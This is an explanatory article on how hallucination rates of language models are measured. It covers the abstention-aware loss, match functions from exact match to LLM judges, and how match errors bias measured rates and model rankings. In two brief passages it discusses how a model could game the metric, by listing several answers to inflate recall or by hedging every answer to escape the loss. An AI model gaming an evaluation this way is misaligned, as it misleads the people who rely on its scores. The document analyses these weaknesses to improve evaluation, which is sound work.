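# Measuring hallucination as a loss: match functions and the error rates they produce

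## What the hallucination loss counts

A language model hallucinates when it gives an answer that sounds plausible but is false. Researchers usually measure how often this happens by asking the model a set of questions and comparing each response with a stored answer. The share of responses that disagree with the stored answers is the model's hallucination rate on that test.

Hallucinations are hard to count because a model can word a right answer in many ways. A person or program has to decide whether "It was Samuel Clemens" matches a stored answer of "Mark Twain". On a test of several thousand questions, a program usually decides, and it is sometimes wrong. A published hallucination rate therefore mixes the model's errors with errors in the comparison. The hallucination loss is the formula underlying such a rate, and writing it out shows where each kind of error enters.

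### The loss on a single question

Let X be a question, for example "Who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*?", and let f(X) be the model's response to it. The reference answer Y is the answer stored with the question, which graders treat as correct; here it is "Mark Twain". The match function m takes the question and two answers, in symbols m(X; Y′, Y), and returns 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they do not. For a model that answers every question, the loss is

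1 − m(X; f(X), Y)

The hallucination loss is 0 when the response matches the reference answer and 1 when it does not. If 180 of 1,000 responses fail to match, the average loss is 0.18 and the hallucination rate is 18%.

Models can also decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, extended the loss to cover this case, which they call abstention. Let A be 1 when the model declines and 0 when it answers. The loss becomes

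(1 − A)(1 − m(X; f(X), Y))

The product is 1 only if both factors are 1, which means that the model answered and its answer did not match.

| What happens | A | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers and the response matches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The model answers and the response does not match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The model declines | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

In the last row, m can take either value because the model here drafts a response and a separate rule then withholds it. The rule computes a confidence score for the question and withholds the response if the score is below a threshold. A withheld response adds nothing to the loss, whether it is right or wrong.

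Two averages describe such a model. The risk is the expected loss, R = E[(1 − A)(1 − m(X; f(X), Y))], over questions and reference answers drawn from the same source as the test. The abstention rate, T = E[A], is the share of questions that the model declines. Neither means much alone, because a model can reach zero risk by declining every question, which makes it useless, or a zero abstention rate by answering every question, however many of its answers are wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore fix a risk that the user will tolerate and look for the lowest abstention rate that keeps the risk at or below that level.

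Lowering a model's risk can mean withholding many of its valid answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model with an error rate of 25% and a confidence score of ordinary quality. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its valid answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, it lost about 28%. The same drop in risk from 25% to 5% could therefore mean that a new model gets more facts right, or that the old one now withholds about half of its right answers.

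The risk also counts declined questions in its denominator. If a model declines 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 100 of the other 400 wrong, its risk is 10%, although 25% of the answers it gives are wrong. Some published rates include declined questions in the denominator, and others count only the questions answered.

### Why the match function takes the question

The match function m needs the prompt X because whether two answers match can depend on what was asked. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Tell me a European capital." If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model responds "London", the response is just as good as the reference, and m should return 1. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", m should return 0 for the same two answers. The question also determines how much detail an answer needs. "1912" and "15 April 1912" match as answers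 to "In which year did the Titanic sink?" but arguably do not if the question asks for the date.

"Agree" can be read in two ways here. On a strict reading, two answers agree if they mean the same thing given the question, so London and Paris never match. On a broad reading, they agree if they are equally correct responses to the question. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow both but find the broad reading more appealing, because it lets the loss handle questions with many right answers. However, to accept "Bratislava" against a reference of "Paris", the match function has to contain the fact that Bratislava is a capital, which the reference answer doesn't provide. The more open the question, the less the reference helps and the more the match function has to determine truth by itself.

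The broad reading predates the work on hallucination. It comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn a model's outputs into sets of candidate answers with a guaranteed error rate. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, wanted to make those sets smaller. They observed that many questions have several admissible answers, but a dataset usually records only one, and which one may depend on who wrote it down. For example, an article on Apollo 11, an article on Michael Collins and an article on a 2019 documentary would each support the claim that Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon, so a search system should get credit for finding any of them. The paper's "admission function", which is the same as the match function, takes the question, the reference and a candidate,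 and returns 1 if the candidate is acceptable.

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) documented the shortcomings of question-answering scores that compare answers word by word, and collected human judgements of whether a candidate answer is equivalent to a reference.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, then applied the admission function to text generation. They wrote it as A(y), where y is the response and the question and reference are built into A, and described it as testing whether a response is "good enough". (This A is unrelated to the abstention indicator above.) Their method samples responses until the collection very probably contains an acceptable one, so their loss is 1 when the collection contains none. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues replaced the collection with a single response or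 a refusal, which gave the loss its present form, and applied it to hallucination. Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, restate the formula unchanged as one case of a more general method.

### The ideal match and the match function in use

The formula doesn't specify who or what computes m. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call m the ground truth in their definitions, but in their experiments they compute it by applying a cut-off to a similarity score. The difference between the two causes most of the problems with measured hallucination rates.

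A match function is meant to reproduce the ideal match, which in practice is the verdict of careful human raters. Quach and colleagues regard people, whether real users or a majority of annotators with clear guidelines, as the most reliable admission function available, but note that their labels are often costly to obtain. The match function in use is a cheaper substitute for these raters. Fisch and colleagues had earlier formalized this in an appendix, where a learned function ĝ approximates the true criterion g and differs from it with some unknown probability, which one can estimate on a small set of hand-labelled examples.

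A match function can go wrong in two directions.

- A *false match* is a wrong response marked as right. Asked who was president of the United States in 2003, a model responds "George H. W. Bush". The reference answer is "George W. Bush". A rule that counts shared words finds nearly all of them and passes the response, although it names the president's father.
- A *false mismatch* is a right response marked as wrong. The model responds "Samuel Clemens", the reference answer is "Mark Twain", and the same rule finds no word in common.

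False matches lower the measured error rate, and false mismatches raise it. Suppose raters check 100 responses and find 20 wrong and 80 right. The match function accepts 3 of the 20 wrong responses and rejects 4 of the 80 right ones, so it marks 17 + 4 = 21 responses as wrong. The true error rate e, the share of responses that are wrong by the ideal match, is 20%. The measured error rate ẽ, the share that the match function marks as wrong, is 21%. The two rates differ by only one point, despite seven mistaken verdicts, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. They won't always cancel. If a model got 60 of the 100 wrong and the match function made mistakes at the same rates, it would accept 9 wrong responses and reject 2 right ones, for a measured error rate of 53%.

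For some purposes it is enough to know the direction of the error. Quach and colleagues consider a conservative admission function, which may reject good responses but never accepts a bad one. Their example is a word-for-word comparison with the reference. The error rate measured this way is never lower than the true one, and they prove that a guarantee calibrated with the conservative rule still holds for the true criterion. But almost no long answers match the reference word for word, so the resulting bound can be too loose to be useful, such as an error rate somewhere below 95%.

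### What the loss leaves out

Even a perfect match function checks a response only against the reference answer, not against the world, so errors in the reference affect the measured rate. If a dataset stores "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a model that responds "Canberra" gets a loss of 1, and a model that repeats the mistake gets a loss of 0. References also go out of date, as with any question about who holds an office, and they can be incomplete. If the stored answer to "Who discovered the structure of DNA?" is "James Watson", then "Francis Crick" is a mismatch on the strict reading of "agree". A rater using the broad reading would accept "Francis Crick" from general knowledge, which is another reason to tell raters exactly which question they are answering.

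How much this matters depends on how hard the references are to write. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The standard automatic grader runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the results. From the judgements of two SQL experts, they estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions in their benchmark have a defective reference query. They also tuned an abstention rule so that the model would return a wrong answer on at most 10% of questions. The rule met that limit by the grader's labels, but by the experts' labels the figure was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. Defective references explain only part of that gap, because the grader also passes a wrong query if it happens to return the same table as the reference. Trivia questions with one-word answers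 very likely have fewer defective references.

The loss also doesn't depend on how confident the answer sounds. "It was certainly 1915" and "I'm not sure, possibly 1915" both get a loss of 1 if the reference is 1912. Some researchers think this defines hallucination wrongly. Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations and treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis offered for consideration. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% define the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be distinguished, and 4 said their own work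 had done so.

It is not obvious, however, that the loss should exclude hedged errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) recorded how often models hedged without being asked and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers, so excluding hedged errors would have lowered the count by about a quarter. The hedges were also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the degree of hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. If the loss excluded every hedged error, a model could reach zero by adding "I may be mistaken" to every answer, which would bring back the problem of the model that always declines. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty as a separate category, which avoids this problem but requires a second rule for what counts as a hedge, and applying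 that rule will produce errors too. The abstention indicator A already has this difficulty when a grader must judge it from the text, since one grader may count "I don't know, but maybe 1915" as a refusal and another may count it as a wrong answer.

Finally, the loss assigns a single value to the whole response. This works well for a question with a one-word answer but poorly for a radiology report, because a report with one wrong finding out of ten gets the same loss as a report with all ten wrong. Similarly, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a whole-answer refusal rate cannot show whether a model gave a useful partial answer. Quach and colleagues handled long reports by splitting them into sentences and applying a separate admission function to each one, so a single response requires several comparisons.

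## How match functions compare a response with a reference

Most match functions compute a number for how alike two answers are and then apply a cut-off. The number is the similarity score s, and the cut-off is the match threshold β:

m(X; Y′, Y) = 1 if s(X; Y′, Y) ≥ β, and 0 otherwise

Match functions differ mainly in how they compute the score s. The oldest count shared words. Later ones compare numerical representations of meaning, and many recent ones prompt a language model. Some classifiers and language models return a verdict without computing a score.

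A puzzle from Temporal Sequences, one of the two datasets that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used, shows how the word-counting rules behave. The task is to work out when Jennifer could have gone to the library, given where various people saw her during the day and that the library closed after 7pm. The reference answer is "1pm to 4pm". Google's Gemini Pro model began its response with "Jennifer could have gone to the library between 1pm and 4pm", which is right. For comparison, an invented wrong response is "1pm to 7pm", which someone might give after overlooking that a witness saw Jennifer at a yoga studio from 4pm.

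### Exact match and containment

Exact match returns 1 only if the two answers are the same string. Programs usually normalise both strings first by converting them to lower case, removing punctuation, and often dropping the articles "a", "an" and "the". After normalisation, "Mark Twain." matches "mark twain", but "It was Mark Twain" still doesn't. Exact match rejects both of the Jennifer responses.

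Containment is more lenient. It returns 1 if the normalised reference appears anywhere in the response, so it accepts both "It was Mark Twain" and "It was not Mark Twain". It rejects Jennifer's correct response, because "between 1pm and 4pm" does not contain "1pm to 4pm".

### Counting shared words

Token-based scores give partial credit. A token here is simply a word. Let n be the number of words in the response, r the number in the reference, and k the number that they share. Then

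precision = k / n

recall = k / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2k / (n + r)

Precision is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. Jennifer's correct response has 11 words and includes all three words of the reference, "1pm", "to" and "4pm". Its precision is 3/11, or 0.27, and its recall is 1. Its F1 is therefore 6/14, or 0.43. The wrong response has three words and shares two of them with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

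The same calculation has several names. SQuAD F1, named after a reading-comprehension dataset, removes "a", "an" and "the" before scoring and takes the highest F1 if a question has several references. ROUGE-1 comes from summarization research and also counts single words.

These scores ignore word order. "Germany beat Brazil" and "Brazil beat Germany" have an F1 of 1. ROUGE-L, another score from research on summaries, replaces k with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this length is ℓ, then

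ROUGE-L F1 = 2ℓ / (n + r)

The two football sentences have a longest common subsequence of one word, so their ROUGE-L F1 is 2/6, or 0.33. In Jennifer's correct response, "to" comes before "1pm" ("gone to the library between 1pm and 4pm"), while in the reference it comes after. The longest common subsequence is therefore only two words, for example "1pm … 4pm", and ROUGE-L F1 falls to 4/14, or 0.29. The wrong response has "1pm to" in the same order as the reference, and its score stays at 0.67.

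Gemini Pro's full response was 115 words long. After the first sentence, it explained where Jennifer was at each hour. The table includes the full response as a third row.

| Response | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jennifer could have gone to the library between 1pm and 4pm" (right) | 11 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| "1pm to 7pm" (wrong, invented) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
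| Gemini Pro's full response (right) | 115 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At a common ROUGE-L F1 threshold of 0.3, the match function rejects the right response and accepts the wrong one. If the program dropped the word "the" before counting, the right response, which has 11 words, would score 4/13, or 0.31, and pass. But no threshold on either F1 or ROUGE-L F1 accepts the right response and rejects the wrong one, because the wrong response scores higher on both. Each word counts equally in these formulas, so "to" contributes as much as "4pm", although only the times matter for this question.

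Recall does separate the two responses if the threshold is above 0.67. However, extra content in a response doesn't lower its recall, so "1pm to 4pm or 4pm to 7pm" has a recall of 1. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, warn that a model could exploit this by giving several answers, one of which is right.

### Embeddings

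An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Sentence-BERT assigns one embedding to each answer. If u and v are the embeddings of the response and the reference, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

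BERTScore instead assigns an embedding to every token. It matches each token in the response to the most similar token in the reference, and precision is the average of these similarities. Recall is calculated the same way, but matches each token in the reference to the most similar token in the response. F1 combines the two as before.

Embeddings can detect a match that word counts miss, because a network may have learned to place "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" close together. But texts with similar wording on the same topic also get similar embeddings, even if they contradict each other. For example, "1pm to 4pm" and "1pm to 7pm" differ by one digit and probably have similar embeddings.

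None of the rules described so far uses the question, so they give the pair "1912" and "15 April 1912" the same score whether the question asks for a year or a date.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can take the question into account. One kind tests for entailment. A text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used DeBERTa, a language model already trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They attached the question to each of two answers, ran DeBERTa on the pair in both directions, and counted the answers as equivalent only if each entailed the other. The question is needed because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

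Kuhn and colleagues used this test to group responses by the same model, and they graded responses against references with ROUGE-L. The test can also serve as a match function, but the two-way version is strict. It rejects a correct response that is more detailed than the reference, such as "15 April 1912" when the reference is "1912", because "1912" does not entail the full date. A one-way test, which checks only whether the response entails the reference, would accept the full date. It would also accept "The Titanic sank in 1912 on its third voyage", although the ship sank on its first.

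Other classifiers return a score. AlignScore judges whether one text is consistent with another, using a network trained on seven kinds of task, including entailment, paraphrase detection and fact verification. BEM takes the question, the reference and the response, and was trained on the human judgements of answer equivalence collected for *Tomayto, Tomahto*. Because BEM learned its standard from those examples, it may not apply the same standard to responses that look very different from them, such as the long explanations that recent models write.

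### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with the question, the response, the reference answer and instructions for comparing them. It needs no training for the task, but the wording of the prompt determines what it compares and what it can return.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used Gemini Pro, the model that had also written the responses, as the judge. Given a question and two "candidate answers", C and D, it rates how similar the answers are, in the context of the question, from 0 to 10. The prompt doesn't identify either answer as the reference, since the researchers also used it to compare a model's responses with one another. A score of 7 or more counts as a match. The prompt doesn't define what a 7 means, so the researchers had to choose the threshold by checking 100 pairs of answers by hand.

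Other judges return a category. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to classify each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and counts both incorrect responses and refusals as hallucinations. Under the loss defined above, a refusal gets a loss of 0. If a model answers 150 of 1,000 questions wrongly and declines another 100, its hallucination rate is 15% under the loss and 25% under the paper's rule, even if the judge classifies every response correctly.

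Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran three judges on the same answers: one with a five-point scale, one with a score between 0 and 1, and one with a choice between correct and incorrect. All three could also decline to judge an answer, which leaves it without a loss, so the researcher has to drop it or assign it a value. Dropping it can distort the error rate, because the answers a judge declines are not a random sample. In the paper's development data, 79–89% of the answers that earlier graders declined to judge were right, so leaving them out would have raised the measured error rate.

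A judge may also return different results for the same input. On 998 answers, the scores from two runs of each judge differed by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge that chose between correct and incorrect had a difference of 0.018, so it changed its verdict on about 2% of answers. A word count always gives the same result and takes almost no compute, whereas a judge needs a call to a language model for every response.

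### Thresholds in published work

Researchers have used very different thresholds, sometimes for the same score. Kuhn and colleagues count a response as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 is above 0.3, and both *Semantic Density* (2024) and *The Illusion of Progress* use the same threshold. Santilli and colleagues list thresholds from earlier papers. According to their list, Duan and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2024) use 0.5 for ROUGE-L, Chen and colleagues also use 0.9 for Sentence-BERT, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use 0.3 for SQuAD F1. The list also gives a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 for Kuhn and colleagues, but their own paper gives 0.3.

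Some papers report results for several thresholds. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) uses ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) combine two rules in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, counting a response to a SQuAD question as correct if it contains a reference answer or has an F1 of at least 0.8 with one.

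The last two columns of the table show each word-based rule's score for the 11-word right response and the invented wrong one. A dash marks a score that requires a neural network.

| Similarity score | Threshold | Work | "… between 1pm and 4pm" (right) | "1pm to 7pm" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token recall | 0.5 | Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | accepts | accepts |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | Farquhar and colleagues | accepts | accepts |
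| Containment, or token F1 | 0.8 for F1 | Alves and Vermeersch | rejects | rejects |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | Kuhn and colleagues; *Semantic Density*; *The Illusion of Progress* | rejects | accepts |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | Duan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | rejects | accepts |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | Santilli and colleagues | rejects | rejects |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.8 | Santilli and colleagues | – | – |
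| Sentence-BERT | 0.9 | Chen and colleagues | – | – |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | Santilli and colleagues | – | – |
| LLM similarity, 0–10 | 7 | Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | – | – |

None of the word-based rules grades both responses correctly. The example shows that two papers can grade the same response differently without either miscalculating. One example can't show how often the word-based rules fail like this, and they do much better on questions with one-word answers.

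### Why verbosity moves the best threshold

The best threshold for F1 or ROUGE-L F1 depends on how many words a model uses. Suppose a right response contains the whole reference, in order, along with other words that don't appear in it. Its F1 is then 2r / (n + r), which reaches the threshold β only if

n ≤ r (2/β − 1)

At an F1 threshold of 0.5, a correct response can be at most three times as long as the reference. At 0.3, it can be about 5.7 times as long, so if the reference is "Paris", the limit is five words. "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and an F1 of 0.29, so the match function rejects it unless it removes articles before comparing. Without that step, the full sentence gets a loss of 1 and "Paris" gets a loss of 0, although both name the same capital.

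Long explanations almost never pass, because most reference answers in question-answering datasets are only a few words long. By the same formula, a 100-word response needs a reference of at least 18 words to reach 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* found that responses by Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored below 0.3 when they were longer than 100 tokens, whether they were right or wrong.

A low threshold suits a model that explains its answers, because its correct responses have low scores. It is too lenient for a model that answers in a few words, because wrong responses such as "1pm to 7pm" can score 0.67, while correct ones score close to 1. Santilli and colleagues found that the threshold that agreed best with human raters varied between tasks and depended heavily on response length. With a badly chosen threshold, the match function can give almost every response the same label.

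This was less of a problem when researchers first used word overlap to grade question answering. They trained and tested their systems on the same dataset, so the systems learned to answer in the format of the references. A general-purpose language model hasn't learned that format. Researchers can include a few sample answers in the prompt or tell the model to be brief, but the models in *The Illusion of Progress* often ignored that instruction. Recall avoids the length problem because its formula doesn't include n, which is why Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues preferred it for trivia questions with short references.

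### Recent verifiers

Researchers who train and test reasoning models usually call their match functions verifiers. These models often answer mathematical and scientific questions, where the same answer can be written in many ways, such as "1/2" and "0.5". Recent verifiers combine several of the methods above.

The verifier in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) first extracts the final answer from the place specified in the prompt, normalises it and checks for an exact match. If the strings differ, the program Math-Verify converts both answers into mathematical expressions, and SymPy, a computer algebra system, tests whether they are equal. This test can match x(x + 1) with x² + x. The paper compares a model's answer partway through its reasoning with its own final answer, so a match shows that the model had already reached its final answer, which may be wrong. The same steps work as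 an ordinary match function if one of the two answers is the reference.

Mathematical equality is sometimes too strict. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. A verifier should reject the match if the question requires an exact result, but the rounded answer may be acceptable in an applied problem. They ran an existing verifier on 5,000 examples with known labels, grouped the recurring errors, and wrote a rule for each group. If a program could apply a rule reliably, they turned the rule into code that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". They kept the code only if it caused no new errors when they ran the examples again. Rules that required judgement went into the prompt of an LLM judge.

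To grade a new response, AutoVerifier runs the pieces of code in a fixed order and stops at the first one that returns "correct" or "incorrect". If they all abstain, the LLM judge decides. In the researchers' own tests on four benchmarks, AutoVerifier averaged 93.1% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for exact match and 91.0% for the same language model with the benchmarks' standard prompts. Most of the improvement over exact match therefore comes from using a language model. The code added less than two points to the accuracy of the final prompt, but it removed about a third of the calls to the judge.

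AutoVerifier still treats the reference as correct. FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues developed, uses outside evidence when a response doesn't match the reference. A language model first writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question and summarises the results in a short note. It doesn't see the response at this stage, so the response can't influence which evidence it finds. An LLM judge then fills in a form with five fields:

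- whether the response commits to an answer
- how the answer relates to the references
- whether the note supports it
- whether the judge's own knowledge supports it
- whether it contains a material error, meaning a false statement about the thing asked

A program converts the form into a score B. A response that matches a reference gets 1. If it doesn't match, it gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note doesn't settle the matter and the answer differs from the references, the judge's own knowledge decides, and the score is 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect". Answers that are partly right or less specific than the reference get values in between. A material error multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the response, and the final score is

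s = 0.9B + 0.1h

If the reference wrongly gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, FactForm can still accept "Canberra" because the note supports it. B is then 1, and if h is 0.95, the final score is 0.995. The response "Sydney" also starts with B at 1 because it matches the reference. FactForm can correct this only if the judge marks the response as a material error, which lowers B to 0.25. Otherwise, the wrong response keeps a score of at least 0.9.

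## Theory: how match errors shift a measured error rate

The difference between a measured error rate ẽ and the true error rate e depends on e itself, the false match rate a, and the false mismatch rate b. The false match rate is the share of wrong responses that the match function accepts, and the false mismatch rate is the share of right responses that it rejects.

### The identity and the break-even point

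Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, so that e is 5%, and the match function has an a of 10% and a b of 5%. It accepts 5 of the 50 wrong responses and catches the other 45. It also rejects 5% of the 950 right responses, or 47.5 on average. In total it marks 92.5 responses as wrong, so the measured error rate is 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate. In symbols,

ẽ = e(1 − a) + (1 − e)b

The term e(1 − a) is the share of responses that are wrong and marked wrong, and (1 − e)b is the share that are right but marked wrong. The identity holds for any set of responses, whatever the model or questions, provided a and b are the rates on that same set. Epidemiologists have long used it for medical tests, which miss some ill people and flag some healthy ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) call it the classical misclassification relationship in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge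 Evaluation*.

Subtracting e from both sides gives the bias:

ẽ − e = b − e(a + b)

The bias is zero when the two kinds of mistake cancel, which happens at the break-even point

e* = b / (a + b)

The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below e* and too low when it is above. With a at 10% and b at 5%, e* is one third, and a model with a true rate of 40% has a measured rate of 39%. In the earlier example of 100 responses, a was 15% and b was 5%, so e* was 25%. The measured rate was therefore slightly too high for a true rate of 20% and too low for one of 60%.

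The break-even point e* can be anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on the match function. For exact match, a is close to zero and e* is close to 100%, so exact match overstates nearly every error rate. An LLM judge that works without a reference answer is likely to understate error rates because, as Feng and colleagues note, such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. When a is high and b is low, e* is near zero and most measured rates are too low.

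Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state the same result in terms of accuracy. Let θ = 1 − e be the true accuracy, q₁ = 1 − b the share of right responses that the judge accepts, and q₀ = 1 − a the share of wrong responses that it rejects. The expected measured accuracy is

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

If a match function accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, a model with true accuracy p has a measured accuracy of 1 − ẽ = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p). Measured and true accuracy are equal at the break-even accuracy, p = a / (a + b). In the paper's example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, so the break-even accuracy is 0.75. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%.

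### The floor under low error rates

As e approaches zero, fewer responses are wrong, so ẽ approaches b. The table shows this for a = 10% and b = 5%. Its last column gives the share of responses marked wrong that are in fact right.

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Bias (points) | Right responses among those marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 | 100% |
| 1% | 5.9% | +4.9 | 85% |
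| 5% | 9.25% | +4.25 | 51% |
| 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 22.0% | +2.0 | 18% |
| 40% | 39.0% | −1.0 | 8% |
| 60% | 56.0% | −4.0 | 4% |

At a true rate of 5%, just over half of the responses marked as wrong are actually right. A researcher who read them to learn how the model hallucinates would see more of the match function's mistakes than the model's. The floor also makes improvements look smaller. If a new version of the model halves the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the measured rate falls only from 9.25% to 7.1%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

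False matches matter much less for such a model, because it gives few wrong responses to accept. Doubling a from 10% to 20% would lower the measured rate from 9.25% to 8.75%, whereas doubling b from 5% to 10% would raise it from 9.25% to 14%.

Incomplete references are one source of false mismatches. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about early-grade literacy, reports that some of its lists of expected answers lacked valid ones. The omissions became apparent when many models consistently gave the same unlisted synonym. An omission like this mainly penalises models that know the material. The benchmark takes the majority verdict of three LLM judges, which protects against the quirks of any one judge but doesn't help if all three reject the synonym because it isn't on the list. Feng and colleagues likewise note that averaging judges' scores can't remove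 an error that the judges share.

A published error rate also puts an upper limit on b. If a match function does better than chance, ẽ lies between b and 1 − a, so a measured rate of 2% on a large test means that b was at most about 2% for that model. The same match function may still do poorly on other models.

### Why more questions do not help

With 10,000 questions, a measured rate of 9.25% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8.7% to 9.8%, and the true rate of 5% is far outside it. With 100 questions, the interval would include the true rate, but only because it would be much wider, from about 3.6% to 14.9%. The usual formula for the interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for incorrect verdicts.

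van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, begin their list of five myths about measurement error in epidemiology with the belief that large samples compensate for it. A larger sample brings an estimate closer to its expected value, which here is 9.25%.

Lee and colleagues simulated the problem with their example judge, whose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. They generated tests of 1,000 responses at 21 levels of true accuracy and repeated each 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of repetitions. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few levels. By the identity, these levels must be close to 0.75, where the bias disappears.

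### Comparing two models

Many studies use error rates mainly to decide which of two models is better. For this purpose it helps to rewrite the identity as a straight line:

ẽ = b + Je, where J = 1 − a − b

J is Youden's J, a measure of the quality of diagnostic tests that dates from 1950. It is 1 for a perfect match function and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If a and b are the same for models A and B, then b cancels when we subtract one measured rate from the other:

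ẽ_A − ẽ_B = J(e_A − e_B)

The measured gap is J times the true gap. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a linear filter. As long as J is positive, the better model still has the lower measured rate. With a at 10% and b at 5%, J is 0.85, so true rates of 10% and 8% become 13.5% and 11.8%, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.7.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, but asking more questions helps. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, a 95% interval around the true gap excludes zero once each sample has about 1,570 questions. The measured gap requires about 2,940 per model, partly because it is smaller and partly because rates of 12–13% vary more from sample to sample than rates of 8–10%.

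If a or b differs between models, the measured error rates can rank the models in the wrong order. In the example below, the match function accepts 10% of wrong responses from each model, but it rejects more of model B's right responses.

| | True error rate | a | b | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 10% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Model B | 8% | 10% | 6% | 12.7% |

Model B's true error rate is 2 points lower, but its measured rate is 1.9 points higher. The measured order flips once b for model B exceeds about 3.9%, so a difference of less than two points in b is enough to reverse the ranking. A larger test would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 10,000 questions per model, the 95% interval around the measured gap is about 1.9 ± 0.9 points, which excludes zero.

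In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) gives the general rule that the error in a measured gap between two models is the difference between their biases. Each model's bias is (1 − e)b − ea, calculated with its own e, a and b. The measured gap is therefore correct if the biases are equal, even when they are large. Small biases can reverse the gap if they have opposite signs.

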